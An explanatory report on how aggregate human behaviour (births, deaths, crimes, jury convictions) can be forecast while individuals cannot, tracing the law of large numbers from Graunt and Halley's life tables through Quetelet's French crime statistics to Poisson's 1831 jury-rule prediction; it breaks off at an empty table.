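# Statistical regularities of mass human behaviour, from Quetelet to online experiments

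## Why a total can be forecast when its members cannot

Statistical regularities of mass behaviour are the steady rates at which births, deaths, crimes, purchases and votes recur in a large population, even though nobody can predict which individuals they will involve. In 1662, the London merchant John Graunt found such a pattern in the city's weekly lists of deaths. According to *Mind the Gaps* (2026), a paper on simulating human behaviour, he saw that single deaths are unpredictable but total deaths are orderly. The Belgian astronomer Adolphe Quetelet later found a similar steadiness in crime. In this report, an aggregate is a total, rate or average over many people, and a base rate is the share of a population that does or undergoes something in a given period.

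For births in the Netherlands from 2021 to 2023, one group of forecasters tried to predict the total and another tried to predict who the parents would be. In its *Forecast* of December 2020, CBS, the Dutch statistics office, expected 499,700 births (the sum of its yearly figures). The actual count was 511,432, or 2.3% more, according to CBS's *Forecast* of December 2024.

*Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 147 researchers tried to predict who would have a child in the same period. Some used government registers covering the income, schooling, housing and family ties of all 5.9 million residents aged 18 to 45. The best model that used the registers picked out 64% of the people who had a child, and 55% of the people it picked had one. Names drawn at random would have been right 15% of the time, since 15% of the whole group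 had a child. The registers therefore helped predict individual births, but nearly half the people the model picked had no child.

The three-year total makes the CBS forecast look somewhat more accurate than it was, because errors in individual years partly cancelled. Births were 11% above the forecast in 2021 and 5% below it in 2023. CBS came much closer when it forecast one year ahead in calmer times. In December 2024 it expected 165,353 births and 174,207 deaths for 2025. *Population growth slows for third consecutive year* (CBS, 2026) gives provisional counts of about 165,900 and 173,300, so the forecasts were off by roughly 0.3% and 0.5%.

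### How chance shrinks with size

Part of the explanation is the law of large numbers. If many people each face the same probability of an event, and one person's outcome doesn't affect another's, then the share who undergo the event becomes ever more certain to lie close to that probability as the number of people grows. Jakob Bernoulli proved this in Part Four of his *Ars Conjectandi* (1713), which Oscar Sheynin translated as *On the Law of Large Numbers* (2005). Siméon-Denis Poisson named the law, according to a French remark in the collection *Theory of Probability and Statistics as Exemplified in Short Dictums* (2021). In *Theory of Probability* (2017), Sheynin ranks it among the high points of the early theory, along with a theorem, proved in essence by Abraham de Moivre, that describes how fast the share approaches the probability.

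If each of n people independently has probability p of doing something, the expected number who do it is n·p. The variance of this count (the average squared distance from the expected count) is n·p(1−p). Its square root, the standard deviation, measures the typical miss, or "spread". The spread grows only as √n while the expected count grows as n, so the spread as a fraction of the expected count shrinks as 1/√n. A population a hundred times larger has a relative spread ten times smaller, so its total can be forecast with a smaller percentage error.

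The probability of an event differs from person to person. Someone aged 85, for example, is more likely to die this year than someone aged 20. These differences do not make the total harder to forecast. When independent events have different probabilities, their count varies slightly less than the formula gives for the average probability. In the extreme case, where 1% of people are certain to undergo the event and the rest are certain not to, the count does not vary at all. Ties between a few people also have a limited effect on the forecast. If the whole population consisted of couples who always acted together, the spread would be about 1.4 times as large, but it would still shrink relative to the count as the population grew.

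### What size does not remove

The assumption that does fail badly is that p itself stays put. An epidemic, a recession or a new law can move the chances of millions of people in the same direction at once, and such a cause is a common shock. To see what it does, let p vary from year to year around its average with standard deviation s. Within any one year people still act independently. Taking p now as the average, the variance of the count becomes

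n·p(1−p) + n(n−1)·s²

The first term is the same as before, with each of the n people contributing p(1−p), the variance of a single yes-or-no outcome. The second term comes from pairs of people, because a year with a high or low p raises or lowers both people's chances of being counted. This gives every pair a covariance of s² (covariance measures how far two quantities vary together), and n people form n(n−1) ordered pairs. The number of pairs grows roughly as the square of the population, so the second term eventually becomes much larger than the first, however small s is.

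If an event has p = 1% in a population of 1 million, the expected count is 10,000. The first term is 9,900 and its square root is about 100, so chance alone produces a spread of 1% of the expected count. If p also varies by 3% of its own value, s is 0.0003 and the second term is about 90,000. The two terms then sum to 99,900, and the spread rises to about 316, or 3.2%. The table repeats the calculation for a smaller and a larger population.

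| People | Expected count | Spread from chance alone | Spread with a 3% yearly wobble in p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 (10%) | 10.4 (10.4%) |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 100 (1.0%) | 316 (3.2%) |
| 100 million | 1 million | 995 (0.1%) | 30,017 (3.0%) |

In the small population, the 3% wobble is barely visible behind the chance variation. At 100 million people, the chance variation has almost disappeared and the wobble remains. With these figures, the two sources of variation are equal at about 110,000 people, and a larger population adds little to forecast accuracy beyond that point. The German statistician Wilhelm Lexis later used the ratio of the total spread to the chance spread (about 3.2 for the population of one million) to test whether a rate was truly stable.

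The forecast for Dutch births in 2021 was 161,300, with a chance spread of about 400. The actual number was 179,441. That miss is about 45 times the chance spread, too large to be plausibly explained by luck among independent couples. *Dalende trend zet door*, in the Dutch magazine Linda, reports that CBS suspects a link with the coronavirus measures. Deaths in 2021 were also far from the forecast, at 170,972 against 157,800; CBS had expected vaccines and better treatment to bring COVID-19 deaths down. In 2025, the misses were only about 1.3 times the chance spread for births and 2.2 times for deaths. Two provisional figures from one year are weak evidence, but they suggest that forecasts for a calm year can come fairly close to the limit set by chance.

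For a forecaster, s should cover only the unforeseen movement in p. An ageing population raises the number of deaths, but a statistics office that knows the ages of the living can allow for this. The unforeseen part tends to grow the further ahead the forecast goes. In December 2020 CBS expected 185,300 births in 2025, about 12% too many, and it listed whether Dutch households would continue to prefer two children as one of its uncertainties. In its December 2024 forecast, the 95% interval for the population is about 0.2 million wide for 2026 and 6.6 million wide for 2070. Migration accounts for some of that width, but independent chance could account for very little.

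### Who is in the total

Suppose a forecaster knew for certain that exactly 10,000 people out of the million would undergo the event. The number of different groups of 10,000 that would make this forecast come true has more than 24,000 digits, and the forecast offers no reason to prefer one group to another. Somebody who used it to name 10,000 people at random could expect to be right about 100 of them. Somebody who answered "no" for every person in the population would be right 99% of the time and would find none of the 10,000. (This is why Sivak and colleagues report the share of parents found and the share of flags that were right, rather than simple accuracy.)

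Information about individuals helps predict which of them will die, though often less than one might hope. Hansen, Mortensen and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting mortality and visualizing health care spending by predicted mortality*, used Danish registers to estimate each older resident's risk of dying during 2016. Of the 1,124,061 people aged 65 and over in their study, 43,838 died, or 3.9%. The standard deviation expected from chance in a group of that size and death rate is only about 205 deaths, less than half a percent of the total. The researchers fitted their model on two thirds of the population and tested it on the rest. It performed reasonably well. In 87% of pairs made up of one person who died and one who survived, it assigned the higher risk to the one who died. Yet only 0.6% of the test group, some 2,200 people, had an estimated risk above 50%. Since 14,613 people in the test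 group died, those 2,200 could have accounted for at most about 15% of the deaths. Most of the people who died had been rated more likely to survive the year than to die.

Hansen and colleagues leave open how much of this reflects true randomness, illnesses that began after the year started, or gaps in the data, but the total does not depend on the answer. *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023) makes the same point about comparisons between groups, where researchers can estimate a group's mean well even when its members differ widely.

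### Three forecasting tasks

"Forecasting behaviour" can refer to three different tasks, and success at one is weak evidence of success at another.

**Forecasting an undisturbed total** means estimating a count assuming that nobody sets out to change it. The forecaster needs past rates and some reason to think the base rate will hold or will change in ways already visible. *Mind the Gaps* observes that insurance risks and public-health rates can be forecast this way without any model of an individual. It excludes election results because they depend on particular people at a particular moment. In the terms used above, s is large for an election, and there are few comparable elections from which to estimate it.

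Forecasting how a total will respond to an intervention requires an estimate of the average treatment effect, which is the difference the intervention makes to the population's mean outcome. The intervention acts through a lever, meaning something that one decision changes for many people at once, such as a rule, default, price, ranking or message. Suppose a message to the million people raises p from 1% to 1.05%. The effect is 0.05 percentage points, or 500 extra events. A long record of steady totals contains no information about this effect if nobody sent such a message during the period it covers.

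The effect is also hard to read off the totals afterwards. With the 3% wobble, the difference between one year's count and the next has a spread of about 450 even when nobody intervenes, so 500 extra events would hardly stand out. Suppose instead that the sender writes only to a randomly chosen half of the population. The common shock affects both halves alike, so it almost entirely drops out when they are compared. The expected difference between the halves is 250 events, with a spread of about 100 due to chance. A response can therefore be measured quite well even in a population whose total is hard to forecast.

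In *Predictability of Complex Systems*, Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025) divide research into explanation, prediction and intervention. They regard prediction as a rehearsal for intervention, because interventions based on a theory that predicts poorly will probably fail. That seems right when a theory is the only guide available. It has less force when somebody can try the intervention on part of the population first, since comparing that part with the rest measures the response without a forecast of the total or a theory of why people respond. Xu and colleagues also raise a difficulty that the example above leaves out, which is that people influence one another, so a stimulus may spread or die away. A researcher can therefore know the typical response to many stimuli without being able to say how strong the response to a particular one will be.

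Forecasting what one person will do requires information that distinguishes that person from others with the same base rate. Neither a steady total nor a known average treatment effect provides it. The 500 extra events could come from 500 people who would have done nothing without the message, or from 5,500 people whom it prompted to act and 5,000 whom it put off.

Adding up good predictions about individuals gives a good total only if their errors mostly cancel. Errors that are independent from one person to the next do so in a large population, but an error that all the predictions share, like a common shock, remains at any population size. The Dutch contest illustrates this. A model that finds 64% of the people who had a child, and is right about 55% of those it flags, flags about 16% more people than had one. Counting its flags would therefore have given a worse total than the CBS forecast,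 which missed by 2.3%, even though the model had learned from the outcomes of 70% of the population in the same years and CBS made its forecast before they began. The teams were trying to identify the right people, not estimate the total, and several of them set their cut-off for flagging someone with that in mind.

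## Life tables and life insurance, 1662 to 1825

A life insurer needs to know how many customers will die in a year, but not which ones. London merchants sold life insurance before anyone could calculate that number, so nobody could check whether a premium was fair. *Actuarial History* (Lewin, 2007) describes the oldest known policy, issued in 1583, which covered the life of a Londoner named William Gibbons for 12 months at a premium of 8% of the sum insured. Gibbons died just before the year was up. The underwriters refused to pay, arguing that 12 months of 28 days had already passed, and lost in court.

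### From burial counts to a life table

London's weekly bills of mortality listed burials by cause, and people used them mainly as a warning to leave town when plague was spreading. Graunt compared the totals over many years in his *Natural and Political Observations*, which an editor's note in *The Economic Writings of Sir William Petty* dates to 1662. He found that chronic diseases and some accidents made up a nearly constant share of burials, while plague and smallpox did not. He included suicide among the steady causes but did not treat this as a puzzle about free choice.

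Graunt also drew up a life table, which lists how many of a starting group are still alive at each age. The bills did not record ages at death, so he had to invent most of it. Lewin explains that each figure after age six is about five-eighths of the one before, which implies a yearly risk of death of 4.6% at every age. An insurer using the table would therefore have charged men of 20 and 70 the same premium.

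The astronomer Edmond Halley had better data. Caspar Neumann, a clergyman in Breslau (now Wrocław), had collected the ages of the city's dead for 1687 to 1691, and his figures reached the Royal Society in London. Halley, in *An Estimate of the Degrees of the Mortality of Mankind* (1693), counted an average of 1,238 births a year. Of these children, 348 died before their first birthday and another 198 before they turned six, which left 692. He then worked upwards through the ages, smoothing the numbers as he went. These are some of his figures, with the yearly risk they imply:

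| Age | Alive | Deaths within a year | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 598 | 6 | 1.0% |
| 40 | 445 | 9 | 2.0% |
| 50 | 346 | 11 | 3.2% |
| 60 | 242 | 10 | 4.1% |
| 70 | 142 | 11 | 7.7% |
| 80 | 41 | 7 | 17% |

Halley had no count of Breslau's population, so he estimated it at 34,000 by adding up the survivors at every age. This method works only if births and deaths stay level for a lifetime and few people move in or out. He preferred Breslau to London partly because it attracted few strangers. Births exceeded burials by 64 a year, and he supposed the Emperor's army might take about that many people.

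Twenty years before Bernoulli published his proof, Halley understood informally that chance irregularities even out as data accumulate. The records contained only about two deaths a year at age 14, but his smoothed table has six. He attributed the difference to chance and expected such irregularities to disappear with 20 years of data instead of five. Chance alone probably does not explain this gap, because six deaths a year would total 30 over five years, with a standard deviation of about 5.5, and the records contained about 10. Fourteen-year-olds may have died less often than the table implies, or the recorded ages may have been wrong. Halley supported his figure with a report that about 1% of the boys at Christ's Hospital, a London school, died each year.

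### From a table to a price

For one year's insurance, the calculation is short. If 346 people aged 50 each insure their lives for £100, the table predicts 11 deaths and claims of £1,100, so each person should pay about £3.18 before interest and expenses. At age 20 the same cover costs about £1. (Halley's text puts the odds of surviving the year at 50 at 38 to 1, but his own table gives about 30 to 1.)

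A life annuity, which pays a fixed sum every year until the buyer dies, requires a separate calculation for each future year. Halley multiplied the chance that the buyer would still be alive by the present value of the payment, meaning the sum that would grow into that payment if lent at interest until then. He then added up the results for all the years. For a person aged 70 who buys £10 a year, at Halley's interest rate of 6%, some of the terms are:

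| Payment after | Alive, out of 142 | Chance of being alive | Present value of a certain £10 | Fair price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 131 | 92% | £9.43 | £8.70 |
| 2 years | 120 | 85% | £8.90 | £7.52 |
| 3 years | 109 | 77% | £8.40 | £6.44 |
| 10 years | 41 | 29% | £5.58 | £1.61 |

Halley's total for all years was 5.32 times the yearly payment, or £53.20. At age 10 the multiple was 13.44.

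Insurance for the whole of life is harder to price, because the risk rises every year while the premium stays level. The Equitable, a London society founded in 1762, sold such policies. Suppose a person aged 40 pays a premium at the start of every year of life, and the insurer pays £100 at the end of the year of death. Halley's multiple for an annuity at 40 is 10.57, excluding any payment made today. Adding the first premium, which is paid today, makes the premiums together worth 11.57 times one premium.

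The £100 can be valued by treating it as a loan at 6%. The lender collects the interest in advance (£5.66 a year) for as long as the person lives, and gets the £100 back at the end of the year of death. The interest is worth 11.57 × £5.66, or £65.49, so the £100 at death must be worth the remaining £34.51. Dividing this by 11.57 gives a premium of £2.98. That is more than the risk costs at 40 and much less than it costs at 70, so the insurer has to save the early surplus to meet later claims.

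Bellhouse (2017) finds that promoters of insurance and annuities typically ignored this mathematics, and that the mathematicians had been trying to value property contracts that depended on how long somebody lived. According to Lewin, pension funds and insurers took half a century or more to build on Halley's work.

### Providence or chance

Halley attributed the irregularities in his figures to chance, but other writers took the stability of such figures as evidence of God's design. John Arbuthnot, physician to Queen Anne, published *An Argument for Divine Providence* in 1710. He used 82 years of London christening records, in which boys outnumbered girls every year. If each sex were equally likely to lead in a given year, the probability of this would be ½ to the power of 82, or about 1 in 5 million billion billion. Arbuthnot concluded that providence supplied the extra boys to make up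 for the greater dangers men face. Johann Peter Süssmilch, a Prussian clergyman, developed the idea in *Die göttliche Ordnung* (The Divine Order, 1741). He counted about 21 boys born for every 20 girls, and argued that more boys die young, so the numbers are roughly equal by the age of marriage.

Arbuthnot's calculation is good evidence against equal chances, but it does not show what made the chances unequal. Nicolaus Bernoulli, Jakob's nephew, pointed out that a steady bias toward boys would explain the record. He compared births to throws of a 35-sided die with 18 sides for a boy and 17 for a girl. With 14,000 births a year, such a die produces an average surplus of 400 boys, with a standard deviation of about 118. Girls would outnumber boys in roughly one year in 3,000, so one should expect more boys in all 82 years. Süssmilch could still say that God had chosen the bias, but the bias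 was enough to explain the yearly regularity.

### How much a large insurer saves

An insurer can use the same reasoning to decide how much money to keep in reserve. Suppose it has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% risk of dying in the year. It expects 10 deaths, and by the square-root rule the chance spread is about 3.1. A reserve of three times the spread covers 9.4 more deaths, or 94% of expected claims. With 100,000 customers, the insurer expects 1,000 deaths with a spread of about 31, so the same reserve rule requires only 9% of expected claims. On policies of £100, the small insurer must hold an extra 94p per customer and the large one about 9p.

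The small insurer is also less safe than the rule suggests, because when few claims are expected, very bad years are more common than very good ones. Its claims would exceed the reserve in about one year in 300, compared with about one in 650 for the large insurer.

### A fund that published its forecasts

The Scottish Ministers' Widows' Fund is an early case where such forecasts can be compared with what happened. From March 1744, ministers of the Church of Scotland and university professors paid a yearly contribution for life, and their widows received an annuity. *Early actuarial work in eighteenth-century Scotland* (1971) names the ministers Robert Wallace and Alexander Webster and the mathematician Colin Maclaurin as chiefly responsible for the fund.

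In 1748 the fund printed its *Calculations, with the principles and data On which they are instituted*, and its trustees later reported how the actual results compared. Electric Scotland's *Alexander Webster*, a biography that takes its account of the fund from the Scots Magazine of 1802, gives the comparison for the first 21 years. The last column shows rough estimates of the spread expected from chance.

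| 1744 to 1765 | Forecast | Outcome | Chance spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members who died | 630 | 615 | 25 |
| Left a widow | 420 | 411 | 20 |
| Left children but no widow | 126 | 124 | 11 |
| Left neither | 84 | 82 | 9 |

Every forecast missed by less than the chance spread, which is about as accurate as anyone could hope for. (The last three outcomes add up to 617 rather than 615, so at least one figure is slightly wrong.) The result is less impressive because Webster finished the calculations in 1748, when he could already have known the deaths of the first few years, and because the biography is admiring. The forecast of the fund's money was less accurate over a longer period. In 1799 the fund held £105,504, 22% more than the £86,449 forecast, although Parliament had changed the fund's rules in 1770.

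The designers were much worse at forecasting what members would choose. Members could pick one of four contribution levels, which bought widows' annuities of £10, £15, £20 or £25 a year. Anyone who didn't choose went into the £15 class. The designers assumed that 54% of members would be in that class and about 3% in the highest. According to the trustees' books, about 21% of the ministers and professors already in post in 1744 were in the £15 class, and about 27% chose the highest. Since the fund charged most of these men too little for each pound of annuity, their preference for large annuities threatened its finances, and Parliament had to amend the scheme by 1749. Webster and his colleagues had long experience of ministers' deaths, but no record of ministers choosing between annuities.

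A widows' fund based on bad calculations can look healthy for years, because members start contributing at once but the number of widows grows slowly. If 20 members die each year and each widow lives another 15 years, the fund pays 20 annuities at the end of the first year and about 300 by the fifteenth. Richard Price, a Welsh minister who wrote on insurance, had warned about one such society. The introduction to a later edition of his *Observations on reversionary payments* reports that its membership fell from 700 in 1772 to 330, while the number of people drawing annuities rose to 217. By then the society was spending £1,740 a year more than it took in.

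### Gompertz's law

By the early nineteenth century insurers had several life tables, each a long column of numbers with its own irregularities. In 1825 the English mathematician Benjamin Gompertz proposed a formula for adult mortality:

μ(x) = B·cˣ

Here μ(x) is the rate at which people of age x are dying, and B and c are constants estimated from a table. Because c is greater than 1, the rate grows by the same percentage each year of age. If c is 1.09, the rate doubles about every eight years, so a rate of 0.5% at age 40 becomes 1% at 48, 2% at 56 and 4% at 64. Gompertz reasoned that people lose equal proportions of their remaining power to resist death in equal short periods of time.

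An insurer could now describe death rates over most of adult life with two numbers, smooth out chance variation in the data, and estimate the risk at ages where it had few customers. The formula also shortened calculations for couples. Halley had to multiply two people's chances together for every future year to price a payment that depended on both. Under Gompertz's law, two people of 40 have a combined death rate of 2·B·c⁴⁰, and when c is 1.09 this equals the rate for one person of 48. Both rates then rise by the same proportion each year, so an annuity that stops when either of the two dies costs the same as one for the 48-year-old.

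The law fails for young children, whose risk of death falls as they grow, and it fits Halley's table rather poorly. In that table the risk doubles between 20 and 40, doubles again by 60, and then quadruples by 80. In 1860 the actuary William Makeham added a constant for deaths unrelated to age, which brings the formula closer to Halley's figures.

### What insurers had to assume

All these calculations treat deaths as independent. For two people aged 18 and 35, Halley multiplied 50/610 by 73/490 and found a 1.2% chance that both would be dead in eight years. Assuming independence is reasonable for strangers but less so for people who share a house, and an epidemic raises the risk of death across a whole city at once. Lewin reproduces a London bill that lists 5,533 plague deaths in one week.

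Insurers also had to assume that the risk in the table would still apply to their customers. If the true risk in the reserve example is 1.1% instead of 1%, the insurer with 100,000 customers should expect 1,100 deaths, but its reserve covers only 1,094. The insurer with 1,000 customers should expect 11 deaths and can pay for 19. If customers live longer than the table predicts, this helps a seller of life insurance but hurts a seller of annuities.

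Finally, the customers had to resemble the people in the table, but those who stood to gain most had more reason to buy. When Halley wrote, the English government was selling life annuities for seven times the yearly payment. By his figures, that was a bad bargain for a buyer of 70, but an annuity on the life of a child of 10 was worth nearly twice the price. In Scotland, the trustees' books show that older ministers chose slightly smaller annuities on average, although the trustees had suspected them of choosing the largest. Married ministers did choose larger annuities than single ones. The fund protected itself against selection mainly by requiring anyone appointed after March 1744 to join. It also barred members from changing class later, because a dying minister could otherwise have secured the highest annuity for his widow with one small payment.

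## Crimes and convictions in France, 1825 to 1837

The designers of the Scottish widows' fund forecast deaths well and choices badly, because they had no record of earlier choices. In 1827 France began to publish such a record for crime. The Ministry of Justice's yearly *Compte général de l'administration de la justice criminelle* covered the country's criminal trials from 1825 onwards, and from 1826 it also gave the age and sex of the accused. Serious charges went to the assize courts, where twelve jurors decided whether to convict. Quetelet's *Research on the Propensity for Crime at Different Ages* (1831, English translation 1984) draws on these reports for the following figures:

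| Year | Accused | Convicted | Share convicted | Accused of crimes against persons | Accused of crimes against property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1826 | 6,988 | 4,348 | 62.2% | 1,907 | 5,081 |
| 1827 | 6,929 | 4,236 | 61.1% | 1,911 | 5,018 |
| 1828 | 7,396 | 4,551 | 61.5% | 1,844 | 5,552 |
| 1829 | 7,373 | 4,475 | 60.7% | 1,791 | 5,582 |

The number of people accused each year never differed from its average by more than 3.4%. Over the period, charges of property crime rose 10% and charges of crime against persons fell 6%, but Quetelet thought these changes too small to matter.

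Killings surprised him most, because so many began in unplanned brawls. France recorded 241, 234, 227 and 231 manslaughters in the four years, and Quetelet believed that even the weapons recurred in the same proportions. He was roughly right about common weapons. Rifles killed between 47 and 54 people a year, and stones 20 or 21. Rarer methods were less regular. Deaths from kicks and punches fell from 28 to 12 and then rose to 21, while drownings and falls went from 6 to 16 to 6 to 1. He described the yearly toll of prisons and scaffolds as a budget that the nation paid with "frightening regularity".

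### The forecast for 1830

Quetelet wrote before seeing the figures for 1830. He expected the four-year average to recur that year, with one person accused for every 4,463 inhabitants and 61 of every 100 accused convicted. In a population of 32 million, that makes about 7,170 accused. He was less confident about 1831, and even less so about later years.

Poisson's *Note sur la proportion des condamnations prononcées par les jurys* (1837) tabulates the outcome from the official reports. In 1830, 6,962 people stood trial and the courts convicted 4,130 of them, or 59.3%. (The note prints 4,136, but its percentage and Poisson's book both give 4,130.) Quetelet's forecast of the number accused was 3% too high, an error about two and a half times the spread expected from chance. His two figures together implied about 240 more convictions than there were. In 1831 the number of accused rose to 7,606,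 6% above his average.

This is a respectable result for a forecast from four years of data. Repeating the 1829 figure would have missed 1830 by 6%. The test was not demanding, though, because Quetelet could also have explained a change in the numbers. He would have expected them to change if France had, and if France seemed the same, he would have concluded that some cause had shifted without his noticing.

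A revolution overthrew the French king in July 1830. Poisson, in *Researches into the Probabilities of Judgements in Criminal and Civil Cases* (1837), suspected that this had made jurors more lenient. In the department of the Seine, which includes Paris, the conviction rate was 66% for 1825 to 1829 and 60% for 1830. He calculated odds of more than 200 to 1 against a drop that large happening by chance. Across France the rate fell a little for both crimes against persons and crimes against property, so a different mix of cases does not explain the change.

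Four years was also a short period from which to conclude that crime is constant. Poisson reports that English courts dealt with about 5,000 accused a year between 1805 and 1811, 6,000 a year over the next seven years and 9,000 a year over the seven after that. By 1832 the number was nearly 21,000.

### The propensity for crime and the average man

Besides predicting the next year's total, Quetelet set out to use the tables to measure how the propensity for crime varied with age, sex, season and climate. He defined this propensity as the probability of committing a crime, assuming people were in similar circumstances. Nobody can observe a probability directly, so he inferred it from its effects. For example, if two men had equal opportunities to be brave, and one performed 500 acts of courage a year while the other performed 300, Quetelet thought it reasonable to say that their courage was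 in the ratio of five to three.

He admitted that nobody could make this measurement on two real individuals, because they might do nothing notable while the observer watched, and either might change in the meantime. The difficulty mostly disappears with large groups. France had about as many men aged 21 to 25 as men aged 35 to 40, and over four years the courts dealt with about five thefts by the younger group for every three by the older. The ratio was almost exactly five to three in two of those years, a little higher in one and a little lower in the other.

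A ratio like this describes the groups but does not show how the propensity is spread among their members. Every young man might be slightly more likely to steal, or a few habitual thieves might happen to be in their early twenties. Quetelet also did not regard the ratio as a measure of wickedness. A crime requires opportunity and means as well as intention, so France and England could have the same propensity for crime but different morals.

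Quetelet's "average man" is a notional person who has the mean value of every trait measured in a population. Quetelet compared him to the centre of gravity of a body. He knew that a mean need not match any real case, and wrote that the average summer temperature in Paris was 18 degrees although the thermometer almost always stood above or below that. Sawyer Sylvester, who translated the book, defends the average man as a research tool that Quetelet never meant as an ideal. This defence is only partly convincing, because in the same book Quetelet treats large departures from the average as ugliness in the body and vice in the character.

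According to Sylvester, Quetelet expected averages to hold steady because constant causes, such as age, sex, education and economic position, affect large numbers of people in the same way year after year. Accidental causes, such as temperament or a chance opportunity, push one person towards a crime and another away from it, so their effects largely cancel in a big total. In the formula given earlier, constant causes determine p, and accidental causes produce the variation that shrinks as the group gets larger. A common shock fits neither description well, because it comes and goes like an accident but does not cancel out. Quetelet could only treat it as a change in the constant causes, which he would discover after a forecast had failed.

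### Guerry's five regions

The French lawyer André-Michel Guerry independently found a similar regularity within France. He described it to Quetelet in a letter of September 1831, which Quetelet printed at the end of his book. Guerry divided the country into five regions. From 1825 to 1829 the north accounted for 41, 42, 42, 43 and 44 of every 100 crimes against property, and the centre for 12, 12, 11, 12 and 13.

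A report to the French Academy of Sciences, printed with Guerry's *Essay on the Moral Statistics of France* (1833), puts the greatest yearly variation in the regions between 1825 and 1830 at one twenty-fifth for crimes against persons and one fiftieth for crimes against property. These figures make sense as changes of four and two percentage points in a region's share of the national total. They can't apply to the number of crimes in each region, because according to Guerry's letter, the rate of crimes against persons in the south fell by 16% in a year, from one for every 9,972 inhabitants in 1826 to one for every 11,830 in 1827.

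A region's share of national crime is easier to forecast than the number of crimes, because the share doesn't change when crime rises by the same proportion everywhere. Guerry's result is therefore better evidence about where French crimes would happen than about how many there would be.

Rates of accusation also varied widely by region. Guerry found one person accused of a crime against persons for every 11,003 inhabitants in the south, and one for every 22,168 in the centre. Among single departments, the rate ranged from one for every 2,199 in Corsica to one for every 37,014 in the Creuse. Quetelet had put the odds that a Frenchman would face a serious charge within the year at 1 to 4,462. That figure is correct for the country as a whole, but few individuals would have had those odds.

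Guerry's regional figures disproved the common claim that the least educated departments had the most crime. Crimes against persons were most common in the south every year, not in the west and centre, where the fewest people could read. The accused were also about as literate as young men in general: in the north, 47% of the accused and 52% of army conscripts could read and write, and in the centre, 24% and 25%. Many people believed that ignorance caused crime and that schooling would reduce it, but the Academy's reporter concluded that instruction had no influence on the number of crimes, at least for the time being. He added that new observations might overturn this. Comparing regions cannot establish how schooling would affect the people who receive it.

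### Crimes that never reached a court

All these tables count people whom the courts dealt with, and Quetelet conceded that the true number of crimes would probably never be known. He wrote that every conclusion from criminal statistics would be "false and absurd" unless the ratio of known to unknown offences was nearly constant.

Quetelet expected the ratio of known crimes to all crimes committed to depend on the type of crime. Where the police were active, almost every murder would come to light, though poisonings might not. Many thefts would stay hidden because the victims overlooked them or did not want to pursue the thief, or because the authorities had no clues. Comparisons over time required only that the ratio for each crime stay the same, and he thought it would as long as the police, the victims and the offenders behaved as before.

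He supported this with the steadiness of the recorded numbers, which is weak evidence. If the courts could try only about 7,000 people a year, the record would show about 7,000 accused whether crime was rising or falling, and the ratio could change a great deal without anyone noticing. The recorded number can also change when behaviour does not. In 1833 a new law transferred many kinds of case from the assizes to lower courts, and the number of accused fell from 7,555 to 6,964, according to Poisson.

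The same difficulty affects the choice between counting the accused and counting the convicted. Guerry preferred the accused, because a crime had usually taken place even when the jury acquitted. The figures for 1831 supported his choice. The number of accused rose by 9% that year, but convictions fell slightly, from 4,130 to 4,098, because the law had made them harder to obtain.

### Institutions as levers

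Quetelet thought the yearly toll of crime could be reduced. If the same causes bring the same effects, changing the causes should change the effects. In a passage from his 1835 book, reproduced on MacTutor's *Adolphe Quetelet on crime*, he finds comfort in the regularity because it shows "the possibility of improving people by modifying their institutions, their habits, their education".

Quetelet could not tell from totals recorded in undisturbed years how much a reform would change them, but he expected progress to be slow. In his 1831 work he wrote that people can modify the laws that govern them, but only so gradually that the causes of crime cannot change abruptly. A jury reform that year had an immediate effect on convictions rather than on crime.

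### One more vote to convict

Poisson studied convictions because he was working on a general law about large numbers. Jakob Bernoulli's theorem assumes that an event has the same probability every time, which is untrue of convictions because the evidence differs from case to case. Poisson's *Note sur la loi des grands nombres* (1836) illustrates his extension of the theorem with coins. Suppose somebody tosses 2,000 different five-franc pieces once each, and every coin has its own slight bias. If 1,200 land on one side, then about 1,200 of another 2,000 coins of the same make should also land on that side, because the average bias hardly differs between such large batches.

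Poisson argued that trials behave in the same way. Each has its own chance of conviction, but thousands of them together give a stable rate as long as the general causes remain the same. He considered this stability natural and thought that only a change in the rate required a special cause, whereas some earlier writers had taken such stability as a sign of providence.

A change in the law supplied one. Until 1831, seven of the twelve jurors could convict, and a jury that convicted by seven votes to five had to say so. In 1831 the law began to require eight votes. If jurors went on voting as before, the new rule would turn the seven-to-five convictions into acquittals and leave all the others alone. From 1825 to 1830 the average conviction rate had been 0.6093, and Poisson put the share of the accused whom juries had convicted by exactly seven votes at 0.0711. The new rate should therefore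 be

0.6093 − 0.0711 = 0.5382

In 1831 the courts convicted 4,098 of 7,606 accused, or 0.5388.

The calculation requires no theory of why jurors vote as they do, but it assumes that the new rule would not change how they voted. This could easily have been wrong. Seven jurors who wanted a conviction might have tried harder to persuade an eighth once they needed one.

Poisson had long known the result for 1831 when he published the calculation, first in his *Note sur le calcul des probabilités* of 1836 and then in more detail in his book and his note of 1837. The two rates, 0.5382 and 0.5388, are also closer than the method would be expected to produce. With 7,606 accused, chance alone gives the yearly rate a standard deviation of nearly 0.6 percentage points, about ten times the gap between them. Even if every assumption were exactly right, the two figures would be this close less than one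 time in ten. A gap of half a point would have supported the method almost as well.

The figure of 0.0711 is also uncertain. According to Poisson's book, it comes from 1,911 seven-to-five verdicts in 26,883 cases between 1826 and 1830. There were about seven accused for every five cases, and Poisson assumed that the share of such verdicts was the same among the accused as among cases, which he said he could not check. If each of the 1,911 verdicts had concerned a single person, the share would be 0.0536 and the predicted rate 0.556.

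A second correction may be needed because, before 1831, convictions by seven votes to five went to the court's five judges, who sided with the jury's minority in 314 of the 1,911 cases. If the official totals of convicted people leave out those 314, Poisson subtracted too much, and the prediction rises from 0.538 to about 0.550. Both corrections together raise it to about 0.564.

Depending on these choices, the predicted fall in the conviction rate is between 4.5 and 7 percentage points, and the actual fall was 7 points. Poisson's reasoning therefore gives the right direction and approximate size of the effect, but the agreement to the third decimal place is partly due to luck and to the assumption that he could not check.

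### Reforms that gave jurors new reasons

In 1832 another law allowed jurors to find extenuating circumstances, which reduced the penalty. Poisson was sure that this would make convictions more frequent, presumably because some jurors had been acquitting people to spare them a harsh sentence. But he wrote that only experience could show by how much, since French jurors had never had this option. The conviction rate rose to 0.5887 in 1832, 0.5895 in 1833 and 0.5990 in 1834.

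| Years | Rule for a conviction | Rate calculated from earlier votes | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
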